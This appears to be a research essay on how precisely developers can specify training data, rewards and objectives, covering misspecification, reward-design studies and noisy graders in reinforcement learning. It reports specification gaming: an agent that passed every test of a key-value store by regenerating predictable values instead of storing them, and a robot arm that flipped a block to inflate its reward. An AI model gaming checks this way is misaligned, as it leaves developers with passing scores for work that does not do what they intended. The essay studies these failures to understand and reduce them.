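# How precisely people can specify training data and objectives, and whether this limits AI performance

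## What a learning system is told, and where the intended task gets lost

Machine learning produces software from examples and scores instead of hand-written rules. Developers choose the examples, decide how to score the program's outputs, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program to improve the scores. The data, labels, objective, tests and instructions they supply make up the program's specification. The intended task is what they want the program to do, whether or not anyone has written it down.

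A few tasks can be specified almost completely. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of picking out the CAPTCHA tiles that contain a traffic light. For most other tasks, the designer has to use a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real aim. Rudner and Toner note that many of the tasks on which machine learning had advanced most were ones where a good-enough proxy was fairly easy to find. For example, the number of misclassified photographs is a proxy for the ability to recognize any photograph, and predicting the next word of a text turned out to be a powerful proxy for answering sensibly.

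People disagree about how much loose proxies harm AI performance and whether they are now what limits it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, argues that the main obstacle to building such systems is the training infrastructure around the model, including trustworthy tests, rather than the model's size. Others would say the limit is computing power, algorithms, or how far skill at one kind of task carries over to another.

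### How developers train a bug-fixing model

Suppose a company wants a model that fixes software bugs. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in stages.

In pre-training, the network processes an enormous quantity of text, including code, and predicts the next word at each point. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this for weeks or months. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next word. People contribute by choosing the text. Anthropic's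 *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, all of it filtered and stripped of duplicates.

This stage does not train the network specifically to fix bugs. A network that predicts code well will continue a sloppy function sloppily if programmers tend to do so. Developers therefore follow it with supervised fine-tuning, in which they supply examples that pair a broken program with a good repair. The loss is the same as before, but the algorithm now applies it to the repair, so the model learns to imitate whoever wrote the repair.

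Next comes reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own repairs and a grader scores them. The grader can be a test suite, an answer key, a person or another model, and the score it returns is the reward. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as a buggy program, a description of what the program should do, a suite of tests and a reference repair. The model receives the program and the description, and returns a revised program. The reward is 1 if the revision passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and does not depend on the reference repair. A common algorithm, group-relative policy optimization, draws several attempts at each task and compares each reward with the group's average. If two attempts out of six pass, the average is one third, so the two passing attempts are two thirds above it and become more probable, while the other four become less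 probable. A task on which all six pass or all six fail contributes nothing.

Developers often get the tests from the history of open-source projects. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, took some of its coding tasks from changes submitted to public GitHub repositories. Each task came with fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The *KAT-Coder* report adds pass-to-pass tests, which check that a repair has not broken something else, and warns that careless construction lets in environments that never run the intended tests. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that combines test results, regression checks and a judge model's assessment of the submitted patch.

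Some qualities, such as a clear explanation of the fix, have no test. For these, developers ask people to choose the better of two outputs and train a reward model to predict the choices. Anthropic pays crowd workers to make such choices, and also publishes a constitution that describes the values it wants its models to have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the two main methods of training models further after pretraining. More of the progress in AI now depends on graders that people have to design, because the report finds that gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from this further training, and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

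The last step is evaluation. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model tested on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, receives the code before the fix and the report of the problem, as a project's maintainer would. The benchmark then runs both kinds of test on the model's patch. Evaluation doesn't change the model's weights, but developers use the results to choose between training recipes, so errors in evaluation can affect the next model.

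### The intended task, the written one, and the behaviour

Ortega and Maini (2018) distinguish three things that people often call "the task." The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is what they build into the system, and the revealed specification is how the system behaves. Rudner and Toner illustrate this with a robot that should move a mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or a wrong final position. The robot's behavior may match neither specification. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use "misspecification" for the gap between the ideal and design specifications.

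The bug-fixing case shows all three levels. A developer wants the bug fixed and the rest of the program left alone. Zhan and colleagues trained a model of 4 billion weights on 5,274 tasks with the pass-or-fail reward, and its pass rate on unseen bugs rose from 36.5% to 55.1%. They also asked the model, before and after training, to fix 1,512 correct programs. The share it left untouched fell from 30.6% to 19.3%. Most of the extra edits seem to have been harmless, since the share of these programs that failed their tests after the model's edits fell slightly, from 19.3% to 17.8%. The request was also misleading, because no fix was needed. But reviewers have to read every changed line, and the reward did not favor smaller edits.

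*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the middle level into the written requirements, a model of the environment in which the software will run, and an evaluator that checks whether the program meets the requirements there. In their example, an AI agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent delivered six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. It had found that the benchmark's values were predictable, and its program regenerated them on the fly instead of storing them. No requirement covered keeping what clients put into the store, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they would not have thought to write one either. The benchmark's values also did not resemble real ones. More realistic values would have blocked the trick, but the requirement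 would still have been missing.

### Missing the objective, or having the wrong one

When a trained model misbehaves, it is tempting to blame the objective. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, insist on a prior question, which is whether the model satisfies its objective in the first place. They write L for the loss over all the cases that the model will meet in use, and use a standard result from statistics to divide up the distance between the trained model and the best conceivable one:

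L(trained model) − L(best possible) = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error arises because a network of a given size cannot represent every function. A 4-billion-weight network may be unable to compute the ideal bug fixer. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample, so the network that does best on 5,274 practice bugs is probably not the one that does best on all bugs. Optimization error arises because the algorithm stops before it finds the best network for the sample. It can be negative, since a run that stops early sometimes does better on new cases than the closest fit to the sample would, which is one reason engineers stop early. Maier and colleagues nevertheless treat all three terms as nonnegative. The sum of the three errors cannot be negative, and in practice it is never exactly zero.

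All of this would hold even if the objective were perfect. Misspecification is a separate problem, which removing the three errors does not fix. Maier and colleagues write G for how well a model satisfies the developer's intent and point out that a guarantee about L does not carry over to G. A model can be nearly optimal by the written measure and still be arbitrarily bad by the intended one. They also argue for a limit on how hard anyone should optimize general-purpose systems. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a paper on image generators, makes the same point about reward models, which can predict their targets accurately and still lead to poor results because the target leaves out part of what the user needs or the user's preferences have since changed.

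Estimation error falls between the two problems, because a finite sample changes the objective that the algorithm optimises. DeepMind (2022) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for systems that competently pursue a wrong goal in new situations even though their specification was correct. From outside, this can look like a bad reward. Developers can roughly tell the cases apart by where the score drops. If the bug fixer does badly on its own practice tasks, the fault lies in the network or the algorithm. If it does well there but badly on new bugs with the same kind of tests, the sample was too small or too narrow. If it also does well on the new bugs but the developers still reject its patches, the tests do not measure what the developers want.

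Every specification leaves out a great deal, but many of the omissions are harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that what matters is whether optimizing the written criterion can select behaviour that violates the intended requirements.

### Four kinds of imprecision

Imprecision in a specification takes several forms, and training responds to them differently.

Random error follows no pattern. A test machine crashes while it is checking a correct fix, and the fix scores 0. *Rufus-Air* tags such runs as aborted and drops them before computing the group average, so that they do not count as wrong answers. If crashes strike good and bad fixes alike, their effects tend to cancel over many tasks anyway. (If they strike long runs more often than short ones they are no longer random, and the model may learn to keep its runs short.)

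Systematic error recurs in the same kind of case, so a model can learn it. Amazon trained a résumé-rating tool on the résumés of people it had hired before. As Rudner and Toner recount, the tool came to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". More résumés from the same source would only have reinforced this pattern. In bug-fixing, overly strict tests can introduce systematic error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, found tests that reject working patches for lacking implementation details the task description never mentions.

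Omission means that something people care about is missing from the specification. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

Underspecification means that several behaviours satisfy the specification equally well. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to recognize insects from natural photographs and could fail when an insect appeared against an unusual background. Insects and foliage appeared together in the training pictures, so a model that relied partly on the foliage could score as well as one that relied only on the insects.

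The last two overlap. The pass-or-fail reward omits any limit on the size of an edit, so a one-line repair and a complete rewrite tie with a reward of 1. In the key-value store, the omission favored a program that failed to store anything, because it was also the fastest.

### Two quantities and one question

Whether imprecision limits performance depends on whether "performance" means the score a grader returns or success at the intended task. From here on, it means success at the intended task. As training raises the score, performance may rise, stall, or fall.

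The best direct comparison in software is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the share they would merge was 24 percentage points below the test score. Both measures were higher for newer models. The merge rate appeared to rise more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when only models that were the best of their time are counted. METR calls this weak evidence. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, so the gap does not establish that they were unable to write acceptable code.

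METR's figures already include a correction for imprecision in the other direction. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the models' merge rates by 68%, since even a flawless programmer might have scored about that with these reviewers. Noisy or overly strict graders can make a score understate performance, just as lenient ones can make it overstate performance. Both may happen in one benchmark. OpenAI's audit judged between 27% and 34% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks to be broken, yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so at least 7% of all tasks must have been broken and still passed.

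So an omission may limit performance without limiting the score, and may even make a high score easier to reach. A fuller specification can recover some of the lost performance. Zhan and colleagues kept the same 4-billion-weight model and the same practice bugs, but added a reward term for the share of edited lines that the repair needed, which they could compute because each task came with a reference repair. The share of correct programs that the model left alone rose from 19.3% under the tests-only reward to 48.0%, an improvement that the pass rate did not reflect, since it stayed at 55.3%.

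The same specification can also produce different results with different models. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight misspecification that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one may end up closer to what the designers intended.

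## Why people cannot state in full what they want

Krentsel and colleagues would not have thought to write down that a database must keep what its clients put into it, though they knew this and could have said so if asked. Other gaps in a specification are harder to close. People have skills they cannot describe, write rules that can be read in several ways, meet cases they never imagined, and sometimes have not decided what they want. More effort helps with some of these problems far more than with others.

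### Skills that people cannot describe

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but cannot explain how they do it. The economist David Autor applied this idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). A programmer writing conventional software has to spell out every step of a task, so tasks that people perform by tacit knowledge are hard to program. Autor's examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, and writing a persuasive paragraph.

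AI researchers had run into this obstacle decades earlier. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A team at Stanford built one of the best known, MYCIN, which used several hundred rules to recommend treatments for bacterial infections. To get such rules, engineers interviewed specialists, tried the program on real cases, and went back to the specialists with its mistakes. This was slow, because a doctor can often see that a diagnosis is wrong without being able to name the rule that would have prevented it. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

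Learning from examples eased the bottleneck. To build a bird identifier today, a developer collects labelled photographs and trains a model to reproduce the labels. The ornithologist who labels them only has to recognize each bird. People can also judge actions they could not perform themselves. Rudner and Toner describe a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgments about which of two videos looked more like a backflip.

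The developer still has to decide which photographs to include, whose labels to trust, and whether mistaking one warbler for another is as bad as mistaking a warbler for a hawk. So the difficulty has moved from writing rules for recognizing a warbler to choosing the data and the objective. I guess most engineers would agree that this is easier.

People also fail to recognize whether a system did what they want when they cannot see the thing that matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for designing reward functions. Two of its authors watched videos of simulated robots and rated whether each had done its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's own scores for simple arm movements such as pressing a button (0.78), but poorly for robots that assist patients (0.36). One of those robots scored well at scratching an itch, but at one point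 it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, a force that is enough to cause severe pain but that a video does not show.

### A speed limit in 52 versions

Even an explicit rule can leave a lot unspecified. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues showed this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a 2013 conference paper that became a chapter of *Robot Law*. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed over a commute of about an hour and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to automate speed-limit enforcement. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

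Programmers had different instructions for writing software to issue speeding tickets. The driver had rarely exceeded the limit, and never by more than 10 miles per hour. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports 498 tickets from the group told to follow the letter of the law and one from the group told to follow its intent. Other programmers worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, according to *If you hate red-light cameras, you'll really hate speeding ticket robots* (Ars Technica, 2013).

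Speeding laws are written for an officer who measures a car's speed once. A sensor produces a stream of readings, and the law does not specify whether fifty consecutive readings above the limit are fifty offences or one. Officers also tend to overlook the first 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit. Drivers may need that allowance, because a test car with its cruise control set exactly to the limit still exceeded it on hills.

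The programmers' instructions differed, so the gap between 498 tickets and one does not measure how much programmers with the same brief would disagree. Two more sentences in the law, one defining an offence and one setting a tolerance, would probably remove much of the variation. But somebody with authority has to choose the tolerance, and following the written rule exactly may not be what anyone wants. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that only one of the programmers was willing to drive under her own program, and only if she could build in an exception for herself. *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds a deliberate gap in professional baseball between the clear rule defining a strike and the version the automated system enforces.

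Statutes are harder to turn into code. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn a short excerpt of the US bankruptcy code into a program that tells people which debts they can shed. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. One part of the excerpt is undisputed: a court considers each kind of debt separately. Another part forgives student loans that would cause "undue hardship," which federal courts judge by two different tests.

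Most of the programs gave wrong advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when a legal expert had helped. Several teams concluded that a fraudster could escape other debts by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right but followed their reading of the text anyway. The computer scientists spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 for the law students, and every team finished before the five-hour limit. The teams had time to catch some of these errors but did not realize they had made any. More research would not have resolved the split over hardship, because there is no single national test. A program could ask where the debtor lives, but a judge would still have discretion in deciding hardship.

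### Cases that nobody had in mind

Economists call a contract complete if it states what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are almost never complete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, and writing down even what they can foresee may cost more than it is worth. Courts also cannot verify some of the facts that a more detailed contract would depend on.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, applies this theory to AI by treating a reward function as a contract between the designer and the machine. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the reward does not cover vases, the robot has no reason to go around it. A human worker's contract does not mention vases either, but the worker avoids the vase because law and custom supply the missing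 term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that machines will need some way to draw on such norms, because no one can write a reward function that covers every case.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind. The reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those scenarios, but weak evidence of what the designer wants in others. A robot that treats its reward as this kind of evidence can be cautious on a type of terrain the designer never considered, or ask a clarifying question.

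In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) suggests borrowing from law, which deals with unforeseen cases partly through standards. A trustee's duty to act in a beneficiary's interest applies even to investments that did not exist when the trust was written. But somebody has to interpret the standard. The "undue hardship" standard covers every debtor, but it does not ensure that two courts will reach the same result.

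### Standards that people have not settled

Sometimes people don't agree on what the right answer is. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human preferences, and the people who compared its answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In METR's study, maintainers also rejected many human-written patches that their own projects had already merged.

How much people disagree depends on what they are judging. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between two raters' scores was 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but 0.54 for whether it had moved naturally. Yet when simulated humanoids flailed their way forward, 70 of 73 ratings were the lowest possible for naturalness. There were only two raters, and both helped write the paper, but it is plausible that people can agree that something is terrible and still disagree about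 which of two decent attempts is better. As a system improves, its training depends more on those finer comparisons.

People also change their minds about what they want. Shreya Shankar and colleagues, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), studied nine practitioners who were building automatic checks for the outputs of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out some of the criteria only by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. A study of nine people cannot show how common this is. Where it happens, thinking harder in advance will not produce a complete specification, but people can get closer to one by looking at outputs early and revising.

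### When experts write the reward

Two studies examined how well specialists turn a goal into a reward function. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, over half of them PhD students, an hour to train an agent that moves around a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible.

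A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct function follows directly from the goal and gives 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from that function, yet 97% of the participants added hints, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. When food and water were close together, 83% of the submitted functions still encoded the task. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that could be maximized by doing something else.

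In a study by Booth and colleagues, one participant gave an agent a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These numbers seem to rank the states sensibly, but the algorithm maximizes the sum of rewards over time. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps without ever eating, while walking to the food risks thirst, which brings −1 per step. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever. In the study, 83% of participants set rewards by ranking states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

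Participants also tuned their reward functions to the algorithm they were using. Of 22 who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than the one they submitted when used with one of three standard algorithms. Participants had only an hour, and a professional team would take longer. But the reward in this experiment had only four numbers and a known right answer, which is true of few real tasks.

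In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 published papers on training cars by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail. For nine, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher total.

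They then asked how much risk each function would accept. If p is the chance that a trip succeeds, driving and staying parked are equally good when

reward(parked) = p × reward(success) + (1 − p) × reward(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives 100 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. This function favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips. Even the strictest of the nine real functions would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk American aged 16 or 17 does.

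These were research systems, and one of them drove in a racing video game. Mild penalties also have a practical use, because a learner that cannot yet drive may respond to a severe penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can write down the true penalty separately, start training with a smaller one, and raise it as the driving improves. Of the eight papers they examined most closely for such training aids, none described separating the aids from the true reward.

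### What more effort can fix

Many of these mistakes were avoidable. Comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for staying parked takes a few minutes of arithmetic, and Booth's participants could have used the goal itself as the reward. Language models now write reward functions that typically far outperform human-written ones, although the resulting behaviour can be unnatural.

Software can also help find unforeseen cases. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a tool that picks driving environments likely to expose flaws in the current reward, so that the designer can revise it. In tests with simulated designers, this produced better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One case that exposed a flaw was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the automated car crashed. However, each simulated designer could consult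 a true reward function and so always knew what should happen on a new road, unlike a person whose criteria are still drifting.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that once AI systems leave the laboratory, people have very little chance of specifying objectives so completely and correctly that more capable machines are guaranteed to produce good outcomes. This seems right about guarantees, but it doesn't imply that incomplete specifications keep systems from performing well. Human workers routinely manage with incomplete instructions, and an omission does harm only if it allows bad behaviour that the system might actually find.

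Conflicting interests are the hardest part of the problem to resolve. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and a car that pleases one group may annoy another. If these groups disagree about the right balance, writing the objective more carefully cannot settle it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a way to measure how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, but someone must still decide whose preferences to measure. The paper also warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences are not what the person really believes.

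## Wrong labels: when errors cancel and when they are learned

Even when people agree on the right answer, some of the recorded labels will be wrong. Annotators misread photographs, and answer keys contain misprints. The number of errors doesn't reliably predict how much they will harm a model. A model can learn the right answers from data in which 30% of the labels are wrong, but a pattern of errors in 5% of the labels can make it permanently wrong.

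### Why random flips cancel

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photograph shows a warbler, and 80% of the birds that look like the one in the picture are warblers. The best yes-or-no prediction is yes. Now suppose a careless annotator flips each label with probability r, whatever the photograph shows. If p is the true probability, the probability of seeing the label "warbler" is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = ½ + (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

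With p = 0.8 and r = 0.3, this is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, which is still above one half, so the best prediction is still yes. Flipping multiplies the probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2r, so the probability stays on the same side as long as r is below one half. When r is one half, the labels carry no information.

Wrong labels increase the amount of data needed. With accurate labels, a majority vote over 9 such birds gives the right answer 98% of the time. With 30% of the labels flipped, the same reliability takes about 70 birds. A model trained on the flipped labels will also be underconfident, giving a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.8, though anyone who knows r can calculate the true figure.

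The errors have to be balanced to cancel. If the annotator misses 40% of the warblers at random but never labels another bird a warbler, a 0.8 probability of the label "warbler" falls to 0.48, and the best prediction changes from yes to no.

Now take an annotator who is careful but mistaken about one thing, and labels every juvenile warbler as some other bird. Juveniles make up 5% of the photographs. A flexible model will learn to recognize juveniles and to call them something else. More photographs from this annotator will make the model surer of its mistake, and the 5% error will remain however many there are. If the same annotator also labels the test photographs, the model can score 100%. (A model too crude to tell juveniles from adults would do better on them, which is one way a student can surpass its teacher.)

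### Costs as a label for medical need

In the 2010s, many American hospitals and insurers used software to find patients who would benefit from extra care. By industry estimates, such software assessed about 200 million people a year. Need is hard to measure, so the developer of one widely used product trained it to predict each patient's medical costs instead. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues examined that product using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

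The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Costs therefore understated how ill they were. At the cutoff score for automatic enrolment in the extra-care programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

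More records of the same kind would not have corrected this error. But when the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label to a combination of cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients with a given score fell by 84%.

### Noisy rewards and the speed of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the label is a grader's verdict on an answer that the model has just written. The grader can reject a correct answer, a false negative, or accept a wrong one, a false positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise both kinds of error in one number:

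J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. A grader that flips each verdict with probability r has J = (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r, so J = 0.4 when r = 0.3. Flipped labels shrink the margin in the warbler example by the same factor, 1 − 2r.

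Let b be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. Group-relative policy optimization usually divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. On average, a correct answer then comes out ahead of a wrong one by J/σ. From this Rad and colleagues derive an equation for how b changes during training:

db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

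Here t is training time and η is the learning rate. The last factor is largest when half the answers are wrong, and it is zero when all are wrong or all are right.

Everything to the right of the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. Rad and colleagues use the phrase "rate, not fate" for the consequence that any grader better than a coin toss leads to the same end point as a perfect one, only more slowly.

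They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. Their equation implies a larger slowdown near the end of training. For a model that starts with half its answers wrong, 30% random flips multiply the steps needed to reach 1% wrong by about 6 and 0.1% wrong by about 18. With a perfect grader, σ shrinks as mistakes become rare, which magnifies the penalty on those that remain. Random flips limit this effect by keeping σ large.

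To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. Before training it solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The results after 1,410 steps were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
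| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at zero, as predicted. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment gives little evidence about where they would have finished, and Rad and colleagues take no position on this.

### What the equation assumes

The end-point claim holds only if training is unlimited and the model already produces a correct answer now and then. If b starts at exactly 1, it stays there.

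It also requires training without a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the model back toward its starting point. With the penalty, b settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the starting model. A noisier grader weakens the reward's pull, so the model stops further from perfection. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) suggest that this may help explain why random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. Those runs had a fixed length and used a KL penalty, but not clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can move the model.

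The most doubtful assumption is that errors occur independently across answers. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model answer 24,998 mathematics questions eight times each and examined the errors rule-based graders made. The correlation between errors on the same question was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight verdicts with that correlation give only as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. Some of the correlation may only reflect differences between hard and easy questions. But a grader that cannot parse a fraction in one answer will probably fail on the same fraction in another.

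Clustered errors sometimes do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the test results for a whole group of attempts at once, which exactly reverses the lesson from that group. If this happens with probability r, the average lesson is still 1 − 2r times the correct one. On simple Python problems, an 8-billion-weight model stayed within 1 point of its no-flip score of 89% at flip rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the uncertainty was larger than those gaps. Flipping 10% of individual results seemed to do more harm than flipping 10% of groups. In all these runs, however, Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so a problem that gave the wrong lesson once would usually give the right one later. They note that this does not represent a grader that keeps making the same mistake.

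### Answer keys that stay wrong

A misprint in an answer key recurs every time the model trains on that question. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that even a key with only wrong answers did little harm. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on such a key, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by about 24 points, compared with about 29 after training on correct answers.

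Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. Sometimes the checking software had treated two forms of the same number as different. Zhu and Kang then screened the whole set with GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, checked samples by hand, and removed 16.4% of the set. They found no remaining screening errors in a final sample of 100.

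They retrained the same model on what was left. When every answer was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the benchmarks, scores fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. On data with 50% wrong answers, Zhu and Kang also tried five algorithms intended to stabilize training or correct for noise. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than the ordinary algorithm trained on clean data, and about the same as the ordinary algorithm trained on the same noisy data.

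Real errors did more damage in a study by Zhu and Kang. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection of questions paired with database queries that answer them, and found and corrected faults in 372 (62%). They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion weights on either the original or the corrected examples. On a test set that other people had corrected, the models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate.

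### Can both results be right?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides studied different kinds of noise. The optimistic results come from randomly flipped labels, while Zhu and Kang's results come from wrong answers that the model tends to give.

The mathematics of J supports this up to a point. Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time and gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and the answer key lists that wrong answer as correct. The grader then rejects every correct answer, so the true-positive rate is 0. It accepts 20 of every 50 wrong answers, so the false-positive rate is 0.4. J for this question is therefore −0.4, and more training makes the model worse at it. If a tenth of the questions are like this and the grader is perfect on the rest, the average J is 0.86. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts from this average that the model will eventually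 answer every question correctly, but it predicts that a tenth of the answers will end up wrong when it is applied to each question separately.

J is negative only if the model sometimes gives the answer in the key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a key active noise. If the model never gives that answer, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, so J is zero and the noise is inactive. In Zhu and Kang's data the noise was very active, since the wrong answers had come from the same model. Training on them produced 149% more reward than training on correct answers. Performance peaked at about step 200, roughly when the model began to see the same wrong answers a second time, and then declined.

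But a negative J on individual questions cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the verdicts on all attempts at 40% of the questions, so that J was −1 on those questions and +1 on the rest. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Training collapsed only when the share of reversed questions reached 50%. Zhu and Kang fairly object that real graders do not flip verdicts at random, but the result still shows that a model can learn mathematics when the rewards are reversed on 40% of the questions.

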